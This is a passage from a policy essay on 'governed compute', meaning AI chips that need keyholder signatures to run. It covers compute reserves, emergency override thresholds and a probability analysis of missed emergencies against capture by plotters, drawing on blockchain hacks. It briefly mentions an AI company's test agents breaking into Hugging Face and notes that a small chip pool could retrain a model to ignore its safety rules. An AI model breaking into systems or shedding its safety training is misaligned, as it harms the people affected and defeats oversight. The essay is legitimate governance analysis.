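The proposed reserve would consist mainly of commitments from government laboratories, universities and companies to hand over a large share of their machines in a crisis. The council compared this to the Civil Reserve Air Fleet, in which airlines commit aircraft to the military for emergencies and get government business in return. The Pentagon has activated that fleet only three times since the 1950s, most recently for the evacuation from Afghanistan in August 2021. Federally funded computing centres might receive money for extra capacity, which they could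 use for their normal work until an emergency came. The council thought they would need about 20% more. It put the other costs at $4 million a year, half for an office and half for software to link the machines.

That office would write criteria for starting and stopping the reserve in foreseeable crises, and would begin the approval process when a crisis met them. A separate federal body would approve activations and the rules for sharing out the machines. If a crisis matched none of the criteria, the office could still ask the overseers to activate the reserve. Staff would rehearse at least once a year.

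Even an unforeseen crisis would go to the overseers, so the blueprint has a fast path but no override. Keyholders could take the overseers' place in a reserve of governed compute. As written, though, the blueprint keeps both the office and its overseers inside the federal government, where one president could probably pressure both.

The National Strategic Computing Reserve does not appear to have ever opened. Cohen and Patel (2024), in *National Strategic Computing Reserve Tabletop Exercise After Action Report*, describe an August 2024 exercise in which 20 experts, mostly from government, worked through a hypothetical gas leak in Chesapeake Bay and a hypothetical eruption of Mount Rainier. The reserve was "not yet an operational entity", and the experts had not settled which crises it was for. The federal disaster agency had over a dozen emergencies in effect, too many to activate the reserve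 for each one, but a reserve that waited for another COVID-19 would be almost useless. The experts expected to solve the technical problems fairly quickly. Getting the legal authority to share machines was harder, and Cohen and Patel warn that it can take months even during a crisis.

NITRD, the federal programme for computing research, has a pilot office whose aims include "pre-approved access protocols", but the latest activity on the office's page is a workshop in March 2025. Money may also be short. The National Science and Technology Council's *Networking and Information Technology Research and Development Supplement* (2026) shows that the president's budget request for 2026 would have cut spending on large computing systems and their applications from $1.89 billion to $1.43 billion. Spending by the National Science Foundation, a founding member of the consortium, would have fallen from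 $207 million to $40 million. The final amounts may differ from these requests.

### How large is too large?

Newer proposals are more concerned with war. Lehane (2026), OpenAI's head of global affairs, asked congressional leaders in a May letter for a dedicated supply of compute "under government control", which he compared to the national oil reserve. OpenAI would presumably sell the models to run on it. The Special Competitive Studies Project (2026), a Washington think tank, wants the Pentagon to arrange access to commercial data centres in advance, as with the air fleet. In *Data centers could help determine who wins the next war*, Ma (2026) reports a retired Air Force general's view that a shortage of compute would be "catastrophic".

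The Pentagon is already planning its own supply of AI compute. Its chief AI officer described three sizes of data centre to a House subcommittee (Stanley 2026, *Written Statement for the Record*). The largest, of 100 megawatts or more, would train very large models on classified data. Regional centres of at least 10 megawatts would adapt models to local needs, and portable units of up to 1 megawatt would run them near the fighting, even with no outside connection. Stanley did not mention any outside party that would have to approve the use of these centres.

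The table estimates what pools of these sizes could do, assuming H100 chips that each need about 1.4 kilowatts, including cooling. As before, eight chips run 50 copies of a model, and each copy reads one message a second. The last column is for a model on the scale of GPT-4, which outside researchers think took about 2 × 10²⁵ operations to train. Newer chips would do considerably more with the same power.

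| Pool | Chips | Copies of a model | Messages read in a day | Time to train a GPT-4-scale model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Small reserve | 100 | 600 | 52 million | 16 years |
| 1 megawatt | 700 | 4,400 | 380 million | 27 months |
| 10 megawatts | 7,000 | 44,000 | 3.8 billion | 12 weeks |
| 100 megawatts | 70,000 | 440,000 | 38 billion | 8 days |

The smallest pool would probably be enough for most disasters, since forecasting storms and mapping damaged buildings take few chips. Cyber defence needs a larger one. If each victim needed two eight-chip servers, investigating an attack on a hundred organisations would take 1,600 chips, which would draw a little over 2 megawatts.

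The 2026 air war against Iran gives an idea of what a pool that size could do in the wrong hands. American planners used Maven, a system that combines intelligence and helps choose targets, to strike 13,000 targets in 38 days. *'Insatiable appetite' for AI* (Breaking Defense, 2026) reports that daily use peaked at about 20 billion tokens, the small pieces of text that a language model reads and writes. 80,000 heavy users of a commercial AI service would use as much. On the cautious assumption that eight H100s process 2,000 tokens a second, 930 chips could have handled all of it. DefenseScoop quotes a much lower figure from Stanley of 894 million tokens a day, which may cover only part of the use and would need about 40 chips. Neither figure seems to include the chips that analysed drone video and satellite images.

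A reserve large enough for cyber defence could therefore also help a power grab. It could help plan raids on opponents and monitor people's messages, though it could not replace an army's soldiers or train a leading model quickly enough to be useful. If each person sends 40 messages a day, 1,600 chips would be enough to read the messages of more than 20 million people, and even the 100-chip pool would be enough for more than a million.

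A cap on the pool's size is still worth having. A government can buy 100 chips without anyone's help, so leaving that many outside keyholder control adds little danger. A 10-megawatt pool could monitor a large country and train a capable new model within months, and nobody has made a case that disaster response needs that much. The cap should also limit how long the pool can be used, because chips, unlike oil reserves, are not used up. Within a month, even 100 chips could retrain an existing model to ignore its safety rules.

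For pools of intermediate size, the rules on use matter more than the number of chips. A pool outside keyholder control is a standing override, because its owners can use it without meeting any condition or alerting anyone. But if the pool runs only models the keyholders have approved, and does no training, it is a form of prior permission. Dividing it among electricity companies, hospitals and regional governments would make it harder for one leader to seize or an enemy to destroy. Stanley says that Iranian drones and missiles targeted commercial data centres in Bahrain and the United Arab Emirates early in the war.

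The think tank's plan raises a different problem, because access to commercial data centres has no natural upper limit. If a president could convert them to military work by declaring a crisis, the reserve would be as large as the industry. Keyholders would need to approve each conversion, or at least a cap on the total.

### Keyholders on duty

With a duty rota, keyholders would answer faster without any change to what they decide. Each keyholder would be an institution with someone on duty day and night. Covering one post around the clock takes five or six people, so seven keyholders would need about forty. If each institution had a 99% chance of answering within an hour, then even under a 3-of-3 threshold, all three would answer within the hour in 97% of cases, compared with 73% if each had a 90% chance.

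American judges can rule on urgent requests within minutes. In *Missouri v. McNeely* (2013), a Supreme Court case about blood tests for suspected drunk drivers, Chief Justice John Roberts noted that judges in Utah had issued electronic warrants in as little as five minutes. But these warrant requests are nearly identical, and a judge who answers in five minutes has to rely on the police officer's account. Reviewers should take longer over a request for 1,000 chips, perhaps an hour for a small first allocation and a day for the rest.

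This would serve most of the response to a cyberattack after the first few minutes, and all but the most urgent work in a pandemic or a war. It passes the test easily because the threshold stays the same. But if forty people have access to keys, a conspirator has more people to bribe or threaten. Each institution could reduce that risk by requiring two of its staff to unlock its key.

Deputies can sign when a whole institution is unavailable. To stop a government from passing off a refusal as an absence, a keyholder who refuses could sign the refusal, and the chips or a public log could then reject the deputy's signature on the same request. Each keyholder should also choose its own deputy, preferably in another city. An attacker could still cut off a keyholder to bring in the deputy, but would gain little if the deputy were equally independent.

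### Approval unless someone objects

Keyholders could also let a request take effect after, say, six hours unless some of them objected. This helps when they are slow or careless about routine requests. It is the mechanism here that most resembles an override, because the chips can run something no keyholder has looked at.

Suppose each of seven keyholders has a 50% chance of seeing a request in time, and everyone who sees a bad request objects. If two objections block a request, a bad one gets through about 6% of the time. If it takes four, a bad one gets through half the time. A plotter could improve those odds by sending the request on a holiday night or by cutting off the keyholders' communications, which a president may be able to do legally in wartime.

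A chip can check a signature it receives, but it cannot detect an objection that never reaches it, and whoever controls the data centre also controls its connections and could block objections. The chip would therefore need signed proof from a public log that the time for objecting had passed without enough objections, which would in effect give the log's operator a key.

The United States has long used a similar rule for large arms sales. The president notifies Congress, and the sale can go ahead after 15 or 30 days unless Congress passes a resolution against it, which the president can veto. Congress appears never to have stopped a sale this way. In May 2019 the Trump administration skipped the waiting period by declaring an emergency over Iran, and approved about $8 billion in sales, mostly to Saudi Arabia and the United Arab Emirates. Congress voted against them, and Trump vetoed the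 resolutions.

Treating the keyholders' silence as consent is safer for continuing a use than for starting one. If they had already approved a hospital's model, the chips could keep running it for 48 hours after its licence lapsed, with no changes and no extra capacity. This would help a data centre cut off by a flood. The keyholders would agree to the grace period when they signed the licence, so they would have given permission in advance.

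### Leaving small workloads alone

The simplest way to avoid delay is to require approval only for very large or new workloads. Laws already single out large training runs, such as the European Union's AI Act, which presumes that a general-purpose model poses systemic risks if its training took more than 10²⁵ operations. With a threshold like that, a weather service or a hospital would never need to contact a keyholder, and a company under attack could use its own machines freely, as Hugging Face did.

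A limit on training is easier to enforce than a limit on running finished models. Chips that train a large model together have to exchange data constantly, and researchers at RAND have proposed hardware that exchanges data quickly only within a fixed group of chips. Copies of a finished model hardly need to communicate with each other, so a government could run 60,000 copies on a hundred separate groups of 100 chips, each group too small to need approval. A limit on running models would therefore have to count all the chips that one owner controls, including those it rents through other companies.

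Requiring approval for new workloads closes part of this gap. An approved model could run anywhere, while a new or altered one would need signatures to run on more than a fairly small number of chips. Small jobs can be exempted without creating an override if the keyholders' powers never covered them, but the exemption becomes an override if a ministry can split a large job into exempt pieces.

### Emergencies nobody foresaw

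This planning covers only emergencies that somebody can imagine. Few people would have prepared for an AI company's own test agents breaking into Hugging Face, and a permission for "attacks by criminals or foreign states" would not have covered it. People also fail to plan for disasters they can imagine. When Cohen and Patel developed their gas-leak scenario, they found little preparation for a large spill at sea, although saboteurs had blown up the Nord Stream pipelines less than two years earlier.

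But defenders often need the same few things whatever the cause. A permission to search logs for any intruders would have covered the attack on Hugging Face. Keyholders can write their permissions around such tasks and use rehearsals to find gaps. The 2024 exercise revealed a shortage of legal authority that would have been much worse to discover after a volcano had erupted.

For other urgent uses, keyholders on duty could consider a new request within the hour and release a small allocation while they studied a larger one. A government would still be stuck if it had a task that no approved model could do, needed far more compute for it within hours than any reserve held, and could not reach four of the seven keyholders or their deputies because of an attack. It would also be stuck if it could reach all the keyholders and they refused. In that case, it would be asking for a way around their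 judgement, which rotas and reserves are not meant to provide.

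## How can the two risks be weighed against each other?

In *The Calculus of Consent* (1962), the economists James Buchanan and Gordon Tullock studied the general trade-off between low and high thresholds by asking how many members of a group should have to agree before it acts. Their chapter *A Generalized Economic Theory of Constitutions* describes two costs. The first is the harm a person suffers from other people's decisions, which is highest when any single member can act for everyone and falls to zero when everyone must consent. The second is the cost of reaching agreement, which rises steeply near unanimity because anyone whose consent is indispensable can hold out for better terms. The best rule minimizes the sum of the two costs.

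Buchanan and Tullock conclude that a group should use different rules for different decisions. If a decision could severely harm someone, that person will want a rule close to unanimity. In the next chapter, *The Rule of Unanimity*, they also count failure to act together as a harm. For governed compute, the main harm from failing to act is a missed emergency, in which the keyholders don't approve a genuine request in time, and the main harm from other people's decisions is capture.

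### Seven keyholders, two rules

The inputs below are only illustrative, because nobody has measured how often keyholders of AI compute would answer a request or give in to a threat.

Suppose there are seven keyholders, and each has an 80% chance of answering in time and approving a genuine request, whatever the others do. The binomial formula gives the chance that at least k of n keyholders sign:

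P(at least k of n) = the sum, for i from k to n, of C(n, i) × pⁱ × (1 − p)ⁿ⁻ⁱ

Here p is each keyholder's chance of signing, and C(n, i) is the number of ways to choose i keyholders from n. With a 4-of-7 threshold, the sum is 96.7%, so the rule fails 3.3% of the time. An emergency rule that needs only two signatures fails 0.04% of the time.

The same formula gives the risk of capture if p is the chance that plotters can coerce, bribe or deceive a given keyholder. If that chance is 10%, an attempt succeeds 0.27% of the time under 4 of 7 and 15% of the time under 2 of 7. Requiring two signatures instead of four makes a missed emergency about 90 times less likely and a successful capture about 55 times more likely.

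The 15% applies to the whole system if anyone with two signatures can use the emergency rule at will. Plotters who have two keys would have no reason to look for two more, so the 4-of-7 rule would no longer protect anything. A reliable trigger would help, because if a three-day emergency happened once every five years, the emergency rule would be available for an average of 14 hours a year. But plotters could wait for a real emergency or, like Yoon, try to cause one.

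It also matters whether the rule names the people who can use it. Buchanan and Tullock point out that letting anybody in a group act for everyone is more dangerous than giving the power to one particular person. With the same 10% chance per person, plotters could capture a bypass open to any one of the seven keyholders 52% of the time, but a bypass held by one named official only 10% of the time, which is even lower than the 15% for any two of seven. However, 10% is probably far too low if the official is a president who might be planning the power grab.

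### The break-even ratio

Comparing the two risks also requires estimating how often each situation arises. Suppose a country urgently needs governed compute once every five years (0.2 times a year) and faces one capture attempt a century (0.01 a year). Under 4 of 7, it would miss an emergency about once in 150 years and suffer a capture once in 37,000 years. Under 2 of 7, it would miss an emergency once in 13,000 years and suffer a capture once in 670 years.

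The 2-of-7 rule therefore prevents about 0.0066 missed emergencies a year but adds about 0.0015 successful captures. The first number is about 4.5 times the second, so the rule reduces expected harm only if a successful capture is less than about 4.5 times as harmful as a missed emergency.

The true ratio could be far higher. If a missed emergency cost a country 0.1% of a year's income, and a captured government cost it 10% a year for ten years, a capture would be 1,000 times as harmful. But a missed emergency that lost a war could be as bad as a capture.

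A government could also choose a threshold other than two or four. Sah (1990), in *An Explicit Closed-Form Formula for Profit-Maximizing k-out-of-n Systems*, worked out the best threshold for systems whose parts can fail in two ways, such as a relay that stays open when it should close or closes when it should stay open. He noted that the same mathematics can describe a committee that judges good and bad projects. His formula gives these results for the seven keyholders:

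| Signatures needed | Emergencies missed | Capture attempts that succeed | Best if a capture is this many times as harmful as a missed emergency |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.04% | 15% | 0.02 to 0.7 |
| 3 | 0.5% | 2.6% | 0.7 to 25 |
| 4 | 3.3% | 0.27% | 25 to 900 |
| 5 | 15% | 0.02% | 900 to 32,000 |

At a ratio of 4.5, the two-signature and four-signature rules do equally well, and a three-signature rule does better than both. A designer who wanted an emergency rule could therefore lower the threshold by one signature instead of two.

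Each range is 36 times as high as the one before, because a keyholder is four times as likely to answer as not, and nine times as likely to resist plotters as to give in (4 × 9 = 36). With ranges this wide, a designer needs only a rough idea of the harm ratio to choose a threshold, at least if the other inputs are right.

### When keyholders fail together

The assumption that keyholders answer independently is probably the weakest part of the calculation. *A note on the probability of at least k successes* explains that the parts of a machine can fail together because they share an environment or because one failure puts more strain on the rest. Keyholders could share a telephone network, a capital city under attack, or a government that threatens all of them in the same week.

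The simplest way to represent a shared crisis is to change every keyholder's chances at once:

| Chance that each keyholder answers | Chance that plotters win over each keyholder | Break-even ratio for 2 of 7 against 4 of 7 |
|---|---|---|
| 90% | 10% | 0.4 |
| 80% | 10% | 4.5 |
| 50% | 10% | 60 |
| 80% | 50% | 1.5 |
| 50% | 50% | 20 |

If a crisis cuts each keyholder's chance of answering to 50%, the 4-of-7 rule fails half the time, which makes the case for an override much stronger. The case is weaker if plotters have a 50% chance of succeeding with each keyholder, because they could then defeat the 2-of-7 rule in 94% of attempts.

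In these rows, the average changes and keyholders also tend to fail together. To isolate the second effect, suppose each keyholder has a 90% chance of answering in three emergencies out of four and a 50% chance in the fourth. The average is still 80%, but the 4-of-7 rule now fails 13% of the time instead of 3.3%, and the break-even ratio rises from 4.5 to 15. Testing keyholders only on quiet days would not reveal this higher failure rate.

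Shared pressure from plotters makes the whole system more dangerous but reduces how much the override adds to the danger. Suppose four plots out of five cannot win over anyone, while the fifth has a 50% chance with each keyholder, so the average chance is still 10%. Captures under 4 of 7 then rise from 0.27% of attempts to 10%, while captures under 2 of 7 rise only from 15% to 19%. The gap between the two thresholds narrows, which raises the break-even ratio to 7.5. Where a government can pressure all the keyholders at once, even a high threshold gives little protection.

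Judging by the 90% row, the best alternative to an override is probably to keep keyholders on duty day and night. If that raised the chance of an answer from 80% to 90%, the 2-of-7 rule would be worthwhile only if a capture did less than half as much harm as a missed emergency. Ray and Saraswathi (2025) reached a similar result in *Optimal Threshold Signatures in Bitcoin* for people who protect their savings with several keys. The easier it is for owners to get at their keys, the higher the threshold they should choose.

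Ray and Saraswathi also found that better protection against thieves justifies a higher threshold. The seven-keyholder calculation gives the opposite result. If plotters' chance with each keyholder falls from 10% to 5%, a capture must be at least 160 times as harmful as a missed emergency, rather than 25 times, for four signatures to be better than three. The results differ because Ray and Saraswathi assume that better security makes each increase in the threshold more effective against thieves. Their result about access is therefore a safer guide than their result about security.

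Some keyholders may also be easier to coerce or harder to reach than others. *Asynchronous Authentication* (2023) searched for the best rules when some passwords or keys are easier to lose or leak than others. When a few keys were easy to lose but impossible to leak, the best rule accepted any one of those keys or a majority of the ordinary ones. By the same logic, an institution that nobody could coerce but that was often out of reach might reasonably be allowed to approve an emergency licence alone, though such an institution would be hard to find.

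### Delay, false invocations and invited attempts

The calculation treats an emergency as missed if the keyholders do not answer in time, but in many emergencies a late answer is still useful. *Legitimate Overrides in Decentralized Protocols* (Elem and Talmon, 2026) accounts for delay in its model of blockchain emergencies. The model multiplies the damage per hour by the hours until the emergency is contained, then adds the disruption caused by the response itself. If keyholders who miss the first hour each have an 80% chance of answering in the second, the 4-of-7 rule's failure rate falls from 3.3% to under 0.01%. The override then matters only when the first hour is critical or a shared outage lasts longer.

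Elem and Talmon also include a standing cost, which is the harm an override does by existing, even if nobody uses it. On a blockchain, an override may lower the price of the project's tokens. For governed compute, it might lead another country to stay out of the system or build its own chips without locks. They warn that designers cannot estimate such costs with much confidence.

False invocations could be much more common than captures. Suppose a government makes an unfounded request once every ten years, and each keyholder has a 30% chance of believing it. The 4-of-7 rule would let 13% of these requests through, and the 2-of-7 rule 67%. The lower threshold would add a false invocation about every 18 years. Even if nobody tried to capture the system, these extra false invocations would outweigh the benefit of the override if each did more than about an eighth as much harm as a missed emergency.

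An override can also attract attempts that would not otherwise happen. If it raised the number of attempts from one a century to three, the break-even ratio would fall from 4.5 to 1.5. The Drift robbery, which took only two of five signatures, shows how much effort attackers may make when the threshold is low. According to Coinspeaker's *Drift Says $270M Crypto Hack Was a Six-Month North Korean Intelligence Operation* (2026), the attackers posed as a trading firm, met Drift's contributors at conferences in several countries and deposited more than $1 million of their own money to win trust. They then emptied the vaults in under a minute.

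Protos' *Inside the $280M Drift hack* reports that Drift changed the membership of its security council on 27 March, but that three days later the attackers again had access to two of the five signers. They obtained the signers' approvals in advance and used them on 1 April. The theft is evidence against treating keyholders as independent targets, because one sustained operation reached several of them. It does not prove that the low threshold attracted the attackers, since the money was reason enough to attack.

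### What safeguards do to the ratio

The override in the sample clause needs signatures from an electricity regulator and two keyholders. Suppose the regulator also has an 80% chance of answering and a 10% chance of giving in to plotters, and that four keyholders can still approve a request without the regulator. The system would then miss 0.7% of emergencies, and 1.7% of capture attempts would succeed. The break-even ratio would rise from 4.5 to about 36. Requiring a third keyholder instead of the regulator would give nearly the same results, but the regulator's main job is to check the evidence, which may also prevent false invocations.

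Limits on what the chips may do can help even more. If plotters with two keys could run only 1,000 chips and an approved model, they might do a tenth of the harm possible with full access. The break-even ratio, measured against the harm of a full capture, would then be about 45. A narrow trigger helps in the same way if it blocks nine in ten plots, but it also excludes some genuine emergencies. If it excluded half of them, the ratio would be about 22.

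Some evidence suggests that designers can limit an emergency power without making it ineffective. Elem and Talmon examined 52 blockchain interventions with verified details and measured success by the share of losses that each one contained. Interventions that affected only certain accounts or features had an average success rate of 43.5%, compared with 40.4% for those that affected a whole application or network. The difference is too small to show that narrow powers work better, and most of these interventions stopped something rather than starting it.

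### Harm that nobody can reverse

The break-even ratio treats a capture as a very large version of a missed emergency, but a country may be unable to recover from a capture. After a missed emergency, it can hold an inquiry and lower the threshold, but after a capture, the people who would have raised the threshold may be in prison. In the basic calculation, the 4-of-7 rule has a 49% chance of missing at least one emergency over a century and a 0.3% chance of a capture, compared with 0.7% and 14% for the 2-of-7 rule.

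Because the inputs are guesses, a country has a reason to start with the higher threshold even if the calculation slightly favours the lower one. Under a strict rule it can correct its guesses from experience, while under a loose one it might discover its mistake only through a capture.

Blockchains show the effect on a smaller scale. *Phoenix* (2021), a paper on protecting cryptocurrency, notes that keys attract thieves because nobody can reverse a completed payment. Stone (2026), in *Drift Hacker Moves $61M in Ether Through Tornado Cash*, reports that Drift's victims were getting back about one cent on the dollar more than six months after the theft. A trained model that officials copy out of a governed data centre would be at least as hard to recover.

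Missing an emergency can also cause irreversible harm. People could die because an air-defence system lost its licence, and a country that loses a war may never recover. The argument for caution about overrides is strongest where a missed emergency would only slow an investigation, and weakest where it could lead to conquest.

### What each side would dispute

A defender of overrides could argue that the average harm of a missed emergency may depend almost entirely on a few terrible cases. In Elem and Talmon's sample of 601 blockchain exploits where an intervention might have helped, fewer than 50 caused about 80% of the losses. They also report that a statistical test confirmed that the losses follow a power law, but the test's low p-value would normally be evidence against one. The concentration of losses is clear without the test. A long record of harmless delays would therefore not show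 that the next delay would be harmless.

In the basic calculation, the 2-of-7 rule is worth having if more than about 22% of urgent needs would each do as much harm as a capture if missed, even if missing the others did no harm. If each keyholder has only a 50% chance of answering in those worst cases, the threshold falls below 2%. This is probably the best argument for the rule, because a major attack could both do the most damage and make the keyholders hardest to reach.

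The defender could also cite a theft from the trading platform Balancer in November 2025, which Elem and Talmon describe. Balancer had given its pools of money an emergency pause that expired after a fixed time. The attack succeeded in older pools, where the pause had expired, but the team stopped it in newer pools that still had one. This is unusually clear evidence that an emergency power can prevent losses, though it was only a power to pause.

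An opponent would say the defender exaggerates the need for speed, since duty rotas and prior permission can serve most urgent uses. The opponent would also stress the harm of capture. *International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (2025) points out that if a country's armed forces rely largely on AI, whoever controls those systems in effect controls the country. No country's forces rely on AI to that extent today. If they come to, the harm ratio will rise, and a threshold that was reasonable in 2026 might be too low ten years later.

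The defender could also point out that most declared emergencies do not end in a power grab, and the opponent that governments have often declared them unlawfully. Both could cite Arbitrum's Security Council. Bitcoinist's *Arbitrum Acts Fast* (2026) quotes one member as saying the council spent hours debating whether to freeze the stolen ether in April, so it did not treat its power lightly. But *Arbitrum's $30M Recovery Exposes Centralization Risks* (Brooks, 2026) reports that the council used its emergency powers again by early November, to recover $30 million linked to a different hack. Both uses targeted stolen money, but an opponent could still say that the council had used a power twice in about half a year that people expected it to use very rarely.

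Unannounced drills could settle part of the disagreement. An organiser could call all seven keyholders at three in the morning on a holiday, with their usual phone lines switched off, and count how many answered within an hour. A response rate near 90% would greatly weaken the case for a lower threshold, and a rate near 50% would strengthen it. The organiser could also send a few false requests to see how many keyholders approved them. Nobody can run a realistic drill for threats from a keyholder's own government, so the chance of coercion would remain largely a guess.
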